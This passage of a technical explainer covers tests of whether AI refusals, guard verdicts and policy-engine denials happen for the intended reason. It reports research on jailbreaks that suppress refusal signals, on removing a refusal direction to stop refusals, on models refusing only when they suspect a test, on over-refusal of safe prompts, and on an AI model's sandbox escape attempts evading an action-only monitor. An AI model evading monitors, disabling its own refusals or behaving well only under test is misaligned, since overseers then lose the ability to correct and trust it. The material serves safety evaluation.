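The repairs are a more useful test, because they act on the words that SHAP identified. One adds an instruction to ignore the flagged word, another has a language model rephrase the request, and the third makes the model pay less attention to the word while it generates a reply. Averaged over four Llama models, the shares of prompts answered were:

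| Repair | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 50.3% |
| Instruction to ignore the word | 93.0% | 52.6% |
| Rephrased request | 97.7% | 53.3% |
| Less attention to the word | 95.7% | 61.0% |

Rephrasing removed about three quarters of the false refusals and raised compliance with unsafe prompts by about three points. Reducing attention to the flagged words raised compliance by 5.5 points on safe prompts but by 10.7 points on unsafe ones, so the models evidently relied on those words to recognise many of the harmful requests too. Even without a repair, the four models answered between 28.5% (Llama 2 13B) and 68.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the unsafe prompts, so many of those prompts may be borderline.

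Yuan and colleagues also tested conversations in which an opening scenario makes later questions acceptable, such as a fantasy world where all the violence is magical. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the requests over the first five turns, but only 56% over 20 turns. From the second turn on, the model received up to four of its own earlier replies but not the scenario. Some of the late refusals may therefore have been reasonable, because the words that made the request safe were no longer in the input. Attribution over the final request alone couldn't reveal that those words were missing.

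### Highlighted words that didn't cause the decision

The best-known warning about attribution comes from a study of image classifiers, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on a shortcut: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that the models relied on it, they added the shortcut to other pictures, and the prediction changed more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal models, which the shortcuts affected less than 10% of the time.

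Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when the tester knew about it and looked at pictures that contained it. No method reliably revealed the blur, and pictures without the shortcut gave little sign that a model relied on one. The maps also highlighted the tag for models that didn't rely on it. In a dog-breed task, the similarity between the highlighted area and the tag, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't.

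Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts, the median score for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. With explanations, these people were more cautious but didn't clearly reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help people find shortcuts they don't know about.

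Nguyen's tests are closer to this problem because they use language models. In the main test, Nguyen gave 120 factual questions to OLMoE, a small open model, and computed integrated gradients for each word of its answers. On average, 25% of the attribution fell on the question, 29% on words the model had already written, 10% on the system prompt and 36% on formatting markers. A tester who applied the pass mark above to the whole input would fail almost any model. To find which part of the request led to a refusal, the tester has to hold the model's own earlier words fixed and give them no attribution.

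The ranking of words also depends on which number the tester explains. Nguyen computed attributions for the same output word using its raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. These all describe the same prediction, but the correlations between the resulting rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, and about half of the five highest-ranked words changed. A tester could pick the version that makes a safeguard look good, so the tester has to choose one before running the test.

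OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks. Small changes in the input can switch a word from one sub-network to another, and gradients don't capture that switch. The attributions should have added up to the change in score, but the typical gap was 121% of that change with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the 200-step gap to 17%.

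The rankings were still informative. When Nguyen removed the input words in order of attribution, the score fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the output words tested. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses two related checks. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Good attributions give a large drop for comprehensiveness and a small one for sufficiency.

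Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it seems. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored features taken from a model's activations rather than words in the input. The methods agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed poorly with the effects of switching the features off or strengthening them. In pairs of texts that differed only by an added expression of sentiment, attribution located the addition fairly well (AUROC 0.792), but when the difference was a deletion, the AUROC was 0.520, close to chance.

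Tasawong and colleagues suspect that WildGuard raises false alarms when a prompt lacks the question words it associates with safety. Attribution can only score words that are in the prompt, so it would probably give a high score to some other word instead.

Decisions about harmful requests are also difficult to trace when the request has no obvious keyword. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found that all existing methods did much worse on film reviews, where evidence of sentiment is spread over many words. A request about what to put in a neighbour's tea so that he never wakes up is similar, because no single word makes it dangerous.

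### Why deleted words distort the result

Deleting "kill" from the earlier question leaves "How do I a frozen Python process?" Few people write sentences like that, so the guard's training data probably contained few of them. The fall in its score could come from the missing word or from the broken grammar. Broken grammar could also raise the score, since a guard trained on scrambled attacks might have learned to associate broken text with attacks. Blanking out the word with zeros or a special marker has the same problem unless the model was trained on inputs with blanks.

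*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within a stated margin of error, what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind the model encountered in training. Deletion usually breaks the second condition. Gradient methods tend to break the first because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while a person edits whole words.

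Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it. "How do I stop a frozen Python process?" is a normal sentence, so broken grammar can't explain a low score. The tester then has a paired test and uses attribution only to choose which word to change. A wrong attribution therefore wastes a test but doesn't produce a false conclusion about the guard. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with specialised language models and finds that they rely too heavily on names and topical keywords.

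### Verdicts with a written reason

Some guard models write a rationale with each verdict. A company might give such a guard a numbered policy and ask it to name the clause that a message breaks. Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also cite a policy. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned in training to recall and apply safety policies as it reasons. When asked about equipment for a fentanyl laboratory, it cited a policy on "Illicit behavior" before refusing.

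A policy engine can return the identifier of the rule it applied, but a guard model generates the rule citation as text, which may have little to do with how it reached the verdict. Language models generate text in order, so a rationale can have influenced the verdict only if it came first.

Testers should score the clause a guard cites separately from its verdict. Suppose 100 messages each break one clause of a policy. A guard blocks 90 of them and names the right clause for 54 of those. Its detection rate is 90%, but it gets both the verdict and the clause right only 54% of the time. If 50 of the messages break the same clause, a guard that always cites that clause would get about half of its citations right without using the policy, so testers also need to report results for each clause.

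A correct verdict with a wrong citation can still cause problems. If the guard blocks an advert for stolen credit cards but cites the clause on hate speech, the seller gets a false explanation and the case may go to the wrong reviewer. If the company then relaxes its hate speech rules, nobody can predict whether the guard will still block the advert.

As with the evidence scores in *TRACE*, a citation doesn't prove which cue the guard used, whether the citation is right or wrong. A guard that fires on the word "kill" and always cites the clause on violence would cite the right clause for every murder request that uses the word, but it would also cite that clause for the request to kill the Python process.

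### Finding the sentence that settles a refusal

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether this text affects refusals in four open models. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, specific help).

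They then compared how much the scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied across answers from a single chain. Suppose one chain always leads to refusal and another always leads to help. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. For all four models, fixing the chain reduced the variation considerably. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003. Many prompts led to refusal every time, though, and for those the comparison can't show whether the reasoning mattered.

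To find where the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the chain. They kept only the first sentence of a chain, had the model write the rest ten times and scored the results. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. If the outcomes vary after one sentence but not after two, the second sentence determined the outcome.

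Across 32 such prompts per model, GPT-OSS-20B settled on a decision gradually as it reasoned, while a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs settled early, often after a single sentence. The researchers then started the Llama model's reasoning with different opening sentences from its own chains of thought and generated 15 continuations of each. The table below shows the average scores for a request to explain identity theft with stolen credit cards. The last column is for a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs.

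| Opening of the reasoning | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I came across this really concerning question" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

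The request is equally harmful in every row. The models mostly refused when the reasoning began by describing someone else's question, and helped when it began as a problem the model was working out for itself. A refusal that depends on this choice of words is not firing for the intended reason under the definition by edits. The finding probably exaggerates how fragile refusals are in current products, because the researchers picked prompts with unstable outcomes and the Llama and Qwen models had no documented safety training of their own.

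Resampling has an advantage over deleting words because the model writes every sentence itself. A tester could use it to check whether a policy citation was necessary for a refusal. If GPT-OSS-20B refuses just as often when it continues from the point before the citation, the citation wasn't necessary. The model might cite the policy again, so the tester should count those runs separately and look at how often the model refuses without citing it.

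### Whether the written reasoning shows the real cause

Even when a chain of thought affects the outcome, it may leave out the cue that mattered. The latest evidence suggests developers will be less able to rely on chains of thought. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

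One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Deciding whether to refuse a request is usually much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so such a model could probably do it without writing down its reasoning.

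AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to continue doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's outlook changed similarly that year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described leading models' low control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability,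 but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Monitoring only an agent's actions, without its reasoning, isn't a safe alternative. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escape attempts that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

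A stated reason is still useful as a prediction that a tester can check, which is how Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations. Suppose a chatbot declines to write a satirical speech and explains that the speech is about a real politician. The tester replaces the politician with an invented one, keeps everything else the same and runs both versions 30 times. If the chatbot refuses both equally often, the real name wasn't needed for the refusal.

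## What a model's internal activity shows about a refusal

A chatbot's written reason for refusing may leave out the cue that made it refuse. A tester who can run the model on their own hardware can also examine the numbers it computes while producing its reply. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, has 64 layers, each with 5,120 numbers per token. Researchers have found patterns in activations that correlate with refusal, harmful requests and suspicion of being tested.

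### Computing a refusal direction

To find the pattern for refusal, a tester runs the model on prompts it refuses (the set R) and prompts it answers (the set N). At one layer and one token position, the tester averages the activations h(x) in each set and subtracts:

r = mean of h(x) over R − mean of h(x) over N

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Dividing it by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. The tester can then change the model's activations while it runs:

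- adding the direction: h + α r̂, where α sets the strength
- removing the direction: h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 6) for refused prompts and (2, 2) for answered ones. The difference between the averages is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation (4, 7) has a refusal component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8r̂ from the activation leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has a refusal component of zero.

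In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from chat models' internal activity stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The direction's meaning depends on the prompts used to compute it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sorted prompts by whether the model refused them, while Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, the two methods give the same direction, and nobody can tell whether it represents harm or refusal.

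An internal signal that distinguishes refusals may also reflect something more superficial. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, that separated refusals from wrong answers in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all the refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe was detecting that the model was about to write those words. Taking the difference between the average activations for refusals and wrong answers gave another direction, which also reflected the questions' topics and how recent their subject matter was.

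### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To separate harm from refusal in a model's activations, a tester needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that end the user's turn.

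When the model answered a harmful request, its internal activity at the end of the instruction resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt it resembled its activity for requests it answered. When the model refused a harmless request, its activity resembled that for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and that for refused requests at the end of the prompt. So the earlier position mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one mostly reflects what the model is about to do. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

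Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where the two would have different effects. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

| Request | Unchanged model | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
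| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The cake row alone proves little about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" without it. The bomb row is more surprising because, with the refusal direction added, the model answered that a request to make a bomb couldn't cause harm. This makes sense if the direction mainly pushes the model towards negative words. In a reply to a reader of their blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may produce refusal words without a true decision to decline.

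A tester can use these findings to check individual refusals. The tester takes the model's activations at the last token of each instruction and averages them separately for harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers. For a new request, the tester sees which average its activation is closer to.

| Model's behaviour | Activation closer to harmful requests | Activation closer to harmless requests |
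|---|---|---|
| Refused | consistent with the intended reason | something other than recognised harm probably caused the refusal |
| Answered | the model registered harm but didn't refuse | the model registered no harm |

If the request is harmful, an ordinary evaluation would count a refusal in the top right cell as a success, even though the model seems not to have detected the harm.

The top left cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harmfulness direction can also reflect features other than harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed its direction using 300 prompts from a set of harmful requests and 300 from a set of ordinary chats. Such sets differ in wording and length as well as in harm, so the direction may partly reflect words like "kill". Pairs of prompts that differ only in harm would be better. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction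 varies between kinds of risk, so one computed from questions about weapons may miss fraud.

The result also depends on which layer the tester reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A tester who read layer 12 would get similar readings from both directions and might conclude that every refusal came with recognised harm.

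They also examined successful jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. At the end of the prompt, a jailbreak that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. One that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal intact, and one that hid the request in computer code suppressed both. The model answered the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was present, so a check shouldn't rely on the refusal direction alone. For the persona and rewording attacks, the harm signal was strong once the model had begun to write its harmful reply, so a weak harm signal at the end of the prompt doesn't rule out a strong one a few words later.

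Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful requests activated both directions, before and during the reply. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. They were trying to make refusal depend on recognised harm, which is roughly what "firing for the intended reason" requires.

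Changing the form of a question can also prevent a refusal, even when the dangerous content stays the same. Epifantsev and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons knowledge as open questions, without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. For open questions that the model usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

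The trigger was the instruction to answer with a letter. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters, the probability that the reply would start with a refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%, a real but small effect. The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is very weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to explain the same thing, though a model might reasonably treat the two forms differently because a single letter gives away less than an explanation.

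### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A grader can mistake a lack of knowledge for a safety refusal. For example, a privacy test might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the model might reply that it can't help.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has a request the model can't answer because its subject is fictional or unsupported, a similar request it shouldn't answer because the subject is real and sensitive, and a minimally edited version of each that is answerable or harmless. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused both original requests and answered both edited ones. Three models were standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the other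 three had extra training in both kinds of refusal.

For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for the controls from those for the refused requests to get a direction. The similarity between the two directions, at the layer where it was highest, ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This follows from the similarity by geometry (√((1 + 0.70)/2) is 0.92 and √((1 + 0.79)/2) is 0.95), so it isn't further evidence.

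In the more informative experiment, a probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls also distinguished knowledge refusals from theirs, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. But a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where guessing would give 0.50.

The safety-trained probes did about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, where their accuracy was 0.82 to 0.86. So when such a probe fires, a tester can't tell from that alone whether the model recognised danger or failed to recognise a name.

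The model's internal activity does differ with the reason for refusing, mostly in the last few layers. Son and colleagues found that, in those layers, the difference between the two refusal directions favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals, and "Based" and "presently" for knowledge refusals. In their account, the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. If that is right, some of what a tester reads in the last layers may reflect the explanation the model is about to write, rather than what led it to refuse.

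*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks that need a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these sets typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. These are lower than Son and colleagues' figures, probably in part because the prompts weren't matched for topic and wording, and Son and colleagues report the layer with the best agreement.

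Adding any of the different directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing a direction distinguished the kinds of refusal better. Without the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

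Joad and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They looked for features that were active more often when the model rightly refused than when it rightly answered. Many of these features were shared by several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind or style. Adding any refusal direction apparently activates the shared features, which would explain why the model refuses more whichever direction the tester picks.

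### Refusing because it looks like a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a wrong reason to refuse because being in a test doesn't make a request harmful. If a model declines to write hateful posts only because it suspects an evaluation, it will pass the evaluation but may write the posts for a real user.

Reasoning models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it, so researchers have trained probes to detect evaluation awareness in activations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that such a probe can detect layout instead. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions, which have a distinctive layout, with ordinary chats. Devbunova trained one probe on that contrast and another on data in which tests and ordinary requests each appeared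 in both layouts.

| Prompts for Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled "test" by the usual probe | Labelled "test" by the probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in conversational form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected the layout. The other probe did much better, but its conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues, so it may have learned to detect that collection. Neither probe labelled any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test. Either the model didn't recognise those prompts as tests, or the probes measure something other than the suspicion that would matter for safety.

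Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, went further and changed the model. They had a language model mark the sentences in which QwQ-32B wrote that it might be in a test. They then ranked QwQ-32B's 1.77 million neurons by how much each one's activity differed between those sentences and the rest of the reasoning. To switch off a neuron's response to tests, they held it at its average value from the rest of the reasoning. They did the same with three versions of the open model OLMo 3.

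Changing 5,000 neurons reduced how often the models voiced suspicion that they were being tested, from 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. After the targeted change, QwQ-32B also refused less often, which seems to suggest that some of its refusals depended on suspecting a test.

But the change could have lowered refusal in three ways. First, it removed sentences about tests from the reasoning, which the model processes before it answers. Second, it may have weakened an internal representation of being tested that never appeared in the written reasoning. Third, the neurons might contribute to refusal directly, whether or not the model represents the situation as a test. One of them, for instance, makes words such as "refuse" and "avoid" more likely.

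To measure the direct contribution, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment but left the refusal direction alone. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, they applied

Δ − (r̂ · Δ) r̂

which is the same change without its component along the refusal direction. With 10,000 neurons, the plain intervention lowered QwQ-32B's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench from 59.7% to 54.0%. When they preserved the refusal component, the rate was 57.3%, so this restored 3.3 of the 5.7 points. The table divides the fall between the possible causes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

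| Neurons changed | Fall in refusal rate | Missing text about tests | Direct effect on the refusal direction | Unspoken awareness or other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The written suspicion explains only 4% to 10% of the fall, and about half comes from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. The estimates for 5,000 neurons are too imprecise to draw many conclusions from, but those for 10,000 and 20,000 are more precise. The last column is an upper limit for unspoken awareness because it includes every other effect of the intervention. The researchers note that a refusal direction computed from averages doesn't capture everything that controls refusal, so the direct effect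 may be larger than the table shows.

A tester who looked only at the refusal rates would have attributed the whole fall to evaluation awareness. This mistake is even easier to make with steering, the usual method, which adds or subtracts a direction for "this is a test". When Feng and colleagues steered QwQ-32B away from that direction on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, refusals fell by about a quarter, from 31.0% to 23.1%. The rate at which the model said it was being tested fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a change that could be chance.

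These results come from one model, and they don't show that evaluation awareness is harmless. A paired test could address the question more directly. EvalAwareBench can present the same tasks with or without eight cues that suggest an evaluation. QwQ-32B recognised a safety test in 18.7% of runs with the cues and 1.0% without. Comparing refusal rates between the two versions would show how much the cues affect refusals, without requiring the tester to examine or alter the model's internal activity.

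### Readable information and information the model uses

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse. The information may have no effect on the decision, just as a thermostat can display the right temperature while disconnected from the boiler.

Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that the models' internal harm signal hardly changed. The retrained models recognised harm as well as the originals did, but this recognition no longer led to refusal, so a tester who read only the signal would have missed the change. Because the signal persists even when a model doesn't refuse, a separate detector can use it. Zhao and colleagues built one that caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

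To find out whether a model uses a signal, the tester has to change the signal and watch how the model behaves. Adding a signal shows that it can cause a refusal, and removing it shows whether an existing refusal depended on it. Removal comes closer to answering the tester's question, because almost anything that pushes a model towards refusal will look like a cause if the tester only adds it. The 11 interchangeable directions in the study by Joad and colleagues illustrate this.

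Interventions also have side effects. Removing the refusal direction does little damage to other abilities in chat models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal is harder to separate from those abilities in reasoning models. A reasoning model that stops refusing after an edit may therefore have lost other abilities too. Random edits of the same size can also change a probe's score. On SORRY-Bench prompts, changing 30,000 random neurons in QwQ-32B lowered a probe's score for unspoken awareness about 54% as much as changing the 30,000 neurons linked to tests.

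A tester could take harmful requests that a model refuses and remove the harmfulness direction, leaving out any part of the edit that lies along the refusal direction. If the model then answers the requests and still performs normally on unrelated tasks, but keeps refusing when given a random edit of the same size instead, its refusals probably depended on recognising harm. If it still refuses after the harmfulness direction is removed, either something else was enough to trigger the refusal or the direction missed part of the harm signal.

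### Who can run these checks

All of these methods need access to the model's activations, and the interventions also need control over them while the model generates text. Anyone can do this with an open model, and it can take little data and hardware. Joad and colleagues computed each direction from 32 prompts of each kind, and Devbunova used a single graphics processor. Sparse autoencoders are harder to find. Joad and colleagues couldn't find a public one for one of their three models, so they left that model out of the autoencoder analysis.

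Only the developer of a closed commercial model, or a tester to whom the developer grants access, can examine the model's internal activity. Son and colleagues say that extending their analysis to closed models would require reliable substitutes based on the model's output. Developers use some of these methods themselves. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model in November 2025, as earlier work in which steering against evaluation awareness changed safety-related behaviour. In this kind of experiment, a direct effect of steering on refusal can be mistaken for an effect of awareness. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model registers harm when it refuses.

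If an outsider studies a similar open model instead, the findings may not apply to the original. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training and measured how often each resulting model failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 when two models came from the same base model, but 0.811 when their base models had the same training data but different random starting points and data order. The study compared behaviour rather than internal directions, but if repeating the same training changes which attacks work, a finding about the causes of one model's refusals may not hold even for another model trained on the same data.

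## Policy engines: checking which rule decided

People write a policy engine's rules, and many engines can report which rules applied to a request. Finding out why a request was denied therefore doesn't require probes or edits to a model's activations. A test has to check the reported rules as well as the decision.

### From request to decision

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and the context (other facts, such as an amount). Each rule, called a "policy" in Cedar, either permits or forbids certain requests.

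Suppose a shop's customer-service agent calls a tool to refund $900. A gateway between the agent and the tool holds the call and turns it into a request to the policy engine. In the request, the principal is the customer-service agent, the action is a refund, the resource is the shop's payment system, and the context contains the amount, 900. The engine compares the request with every rule. A rule may apply, not apply, or cause an error, for example because it reads an attribute the request doesn't contain.

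AWS describes how Cedar combines the results:

- If any forbid rule applies, the decision is deny. This is an explicit denial.
- If no forbid rule applies and at least one permit rule does, the decision is allow.
- If no rule applies, the decision is deny. This is default deny.

The agent gets the same answer, "deny", in the first and last cases.

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error and decides using the others. Skipping a permit rule can only make the engine stricter, but skipping a forbid rule can let through a request the rule was written to stop.

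In XACML, an older industry standard for access rules, an error can make the final decision "indeterminate" instead of allow or deny, as Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies*. A test that expects a denial would then fail, and the tester would notice the error, whereas in Cedar the same test could pass even though the rule it was meant to check had crashed.

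### A denial that no rule made

Suppose the shop starts with one rule, which permits refunds of up to $500:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

A tester has an ordinary support agent request a $900 refund and expects a denial. The test passes, but only because the agent's permission doesn't cover a refund that large, not because any rule forbids large refunds.

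Months later, the shop decides that its senior agents should be able to use every customer-service tool:

```
permit (principal in Role::"senior", action, resource);
```

A senior agent can now refund $900 or even $90,000. Rerunning the old test won't reveal this, because that test uses an ordinary agent, whose request the engine still denies.

To prevent this, the shop can write the limit as a rule of its own, which we can call the refund limit:

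```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

Since a forbid rule overrides every permission, it also overrides permissions that nobody has written yet.

### Asserting the rule as well as the decision

A rule-level assertion checks which rule produced a decision as well as the decision itself. For the $900 request, the stronger test has three conditions:

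1. The decision is deny.
2. The refund limit is the only deciding rule.
3. No rule caused an error.

Cedar provides the information for all three. *Struct Diagnostics*, a Docs.rs reference page for Cedar's software library, describes one function that returns the names of the rules that contributed to a decision and another that returns any errors. If no rule applied, the list of names is empty, so a default denial is easy to recognise.

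The third condition is needed because, although the rule that decided the request can't have crashed, another rule might have. Suppose the shop also forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and that rule fails because the request has no order date. The refund limit still stops the $900 request, but a $50 refund on a three-year-old order would go through.

The table shows how four sets of rules handle the $900 request. In the last row, the refund limit looks for an attribute named "total", but the attribute is named "amount" in the request.

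| Rules in force | Ordinary agent | Deciding rule for the ordinary agent | Senior agent | Stronger test, run with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds permitted | deny | none | deny | fails |
| Senior permission added | deny | none | allow | fails |
| Refund limit also added | deny | refund limit | deny | passes |
| Refund limit reads the wrong attribute | deny | none, with an error | allow | fails |

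A test that checks only the ordinary agent's decision passes in every row, including the two in which senior agents can refund any amount.

Before relying on the stronger test, the tester should delete the refund limit and confirm that the test fails. Deleting the limit takes the rules from the third row back to the second. The ordinary agent's decision stays the same, but the list of deciding rules is empty, so the test should fail. If the test still passes, it isn't checking the refund limit.

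Deleting a forbid rule changes Cedar's decision only when it is the only forbid rule that applies and at least one permit rule also applies. If the shop has only the small-refund permission and the refund limit, no request matches both rules, because the permission covers amounts up to $500 and the limit covers amounts above $500. A tester who checked only decisions could then never detect that the limit was missing, however many requests they tried. A test that checks for the limit's name among the rules that decided the request can detect this with one request.

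Rule-level assertions need more upkeep. If the shop renames the refund limit or splits it in two, the test will fail even though nothing is wrong. The upkeep is probably worth it for rules that protect money or private data, but less so for minor permissions. Some denials are supposed to come from default deny, such as when an agent requests a tool that nobody has given it. In those cases, the tester should expect an empty list of deciding rules.

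### Reporting the rule in practice

In AWS IoT, Amazon's service for connected devices, *AuthResult* has three possible decisions: allowed, explicit deny and implicit deny (another name for default deny). It also names the policies that allowed or denied the action and lists any missing context values. A tester can therefore require an explicit denial without interpreting an empty list of policies.

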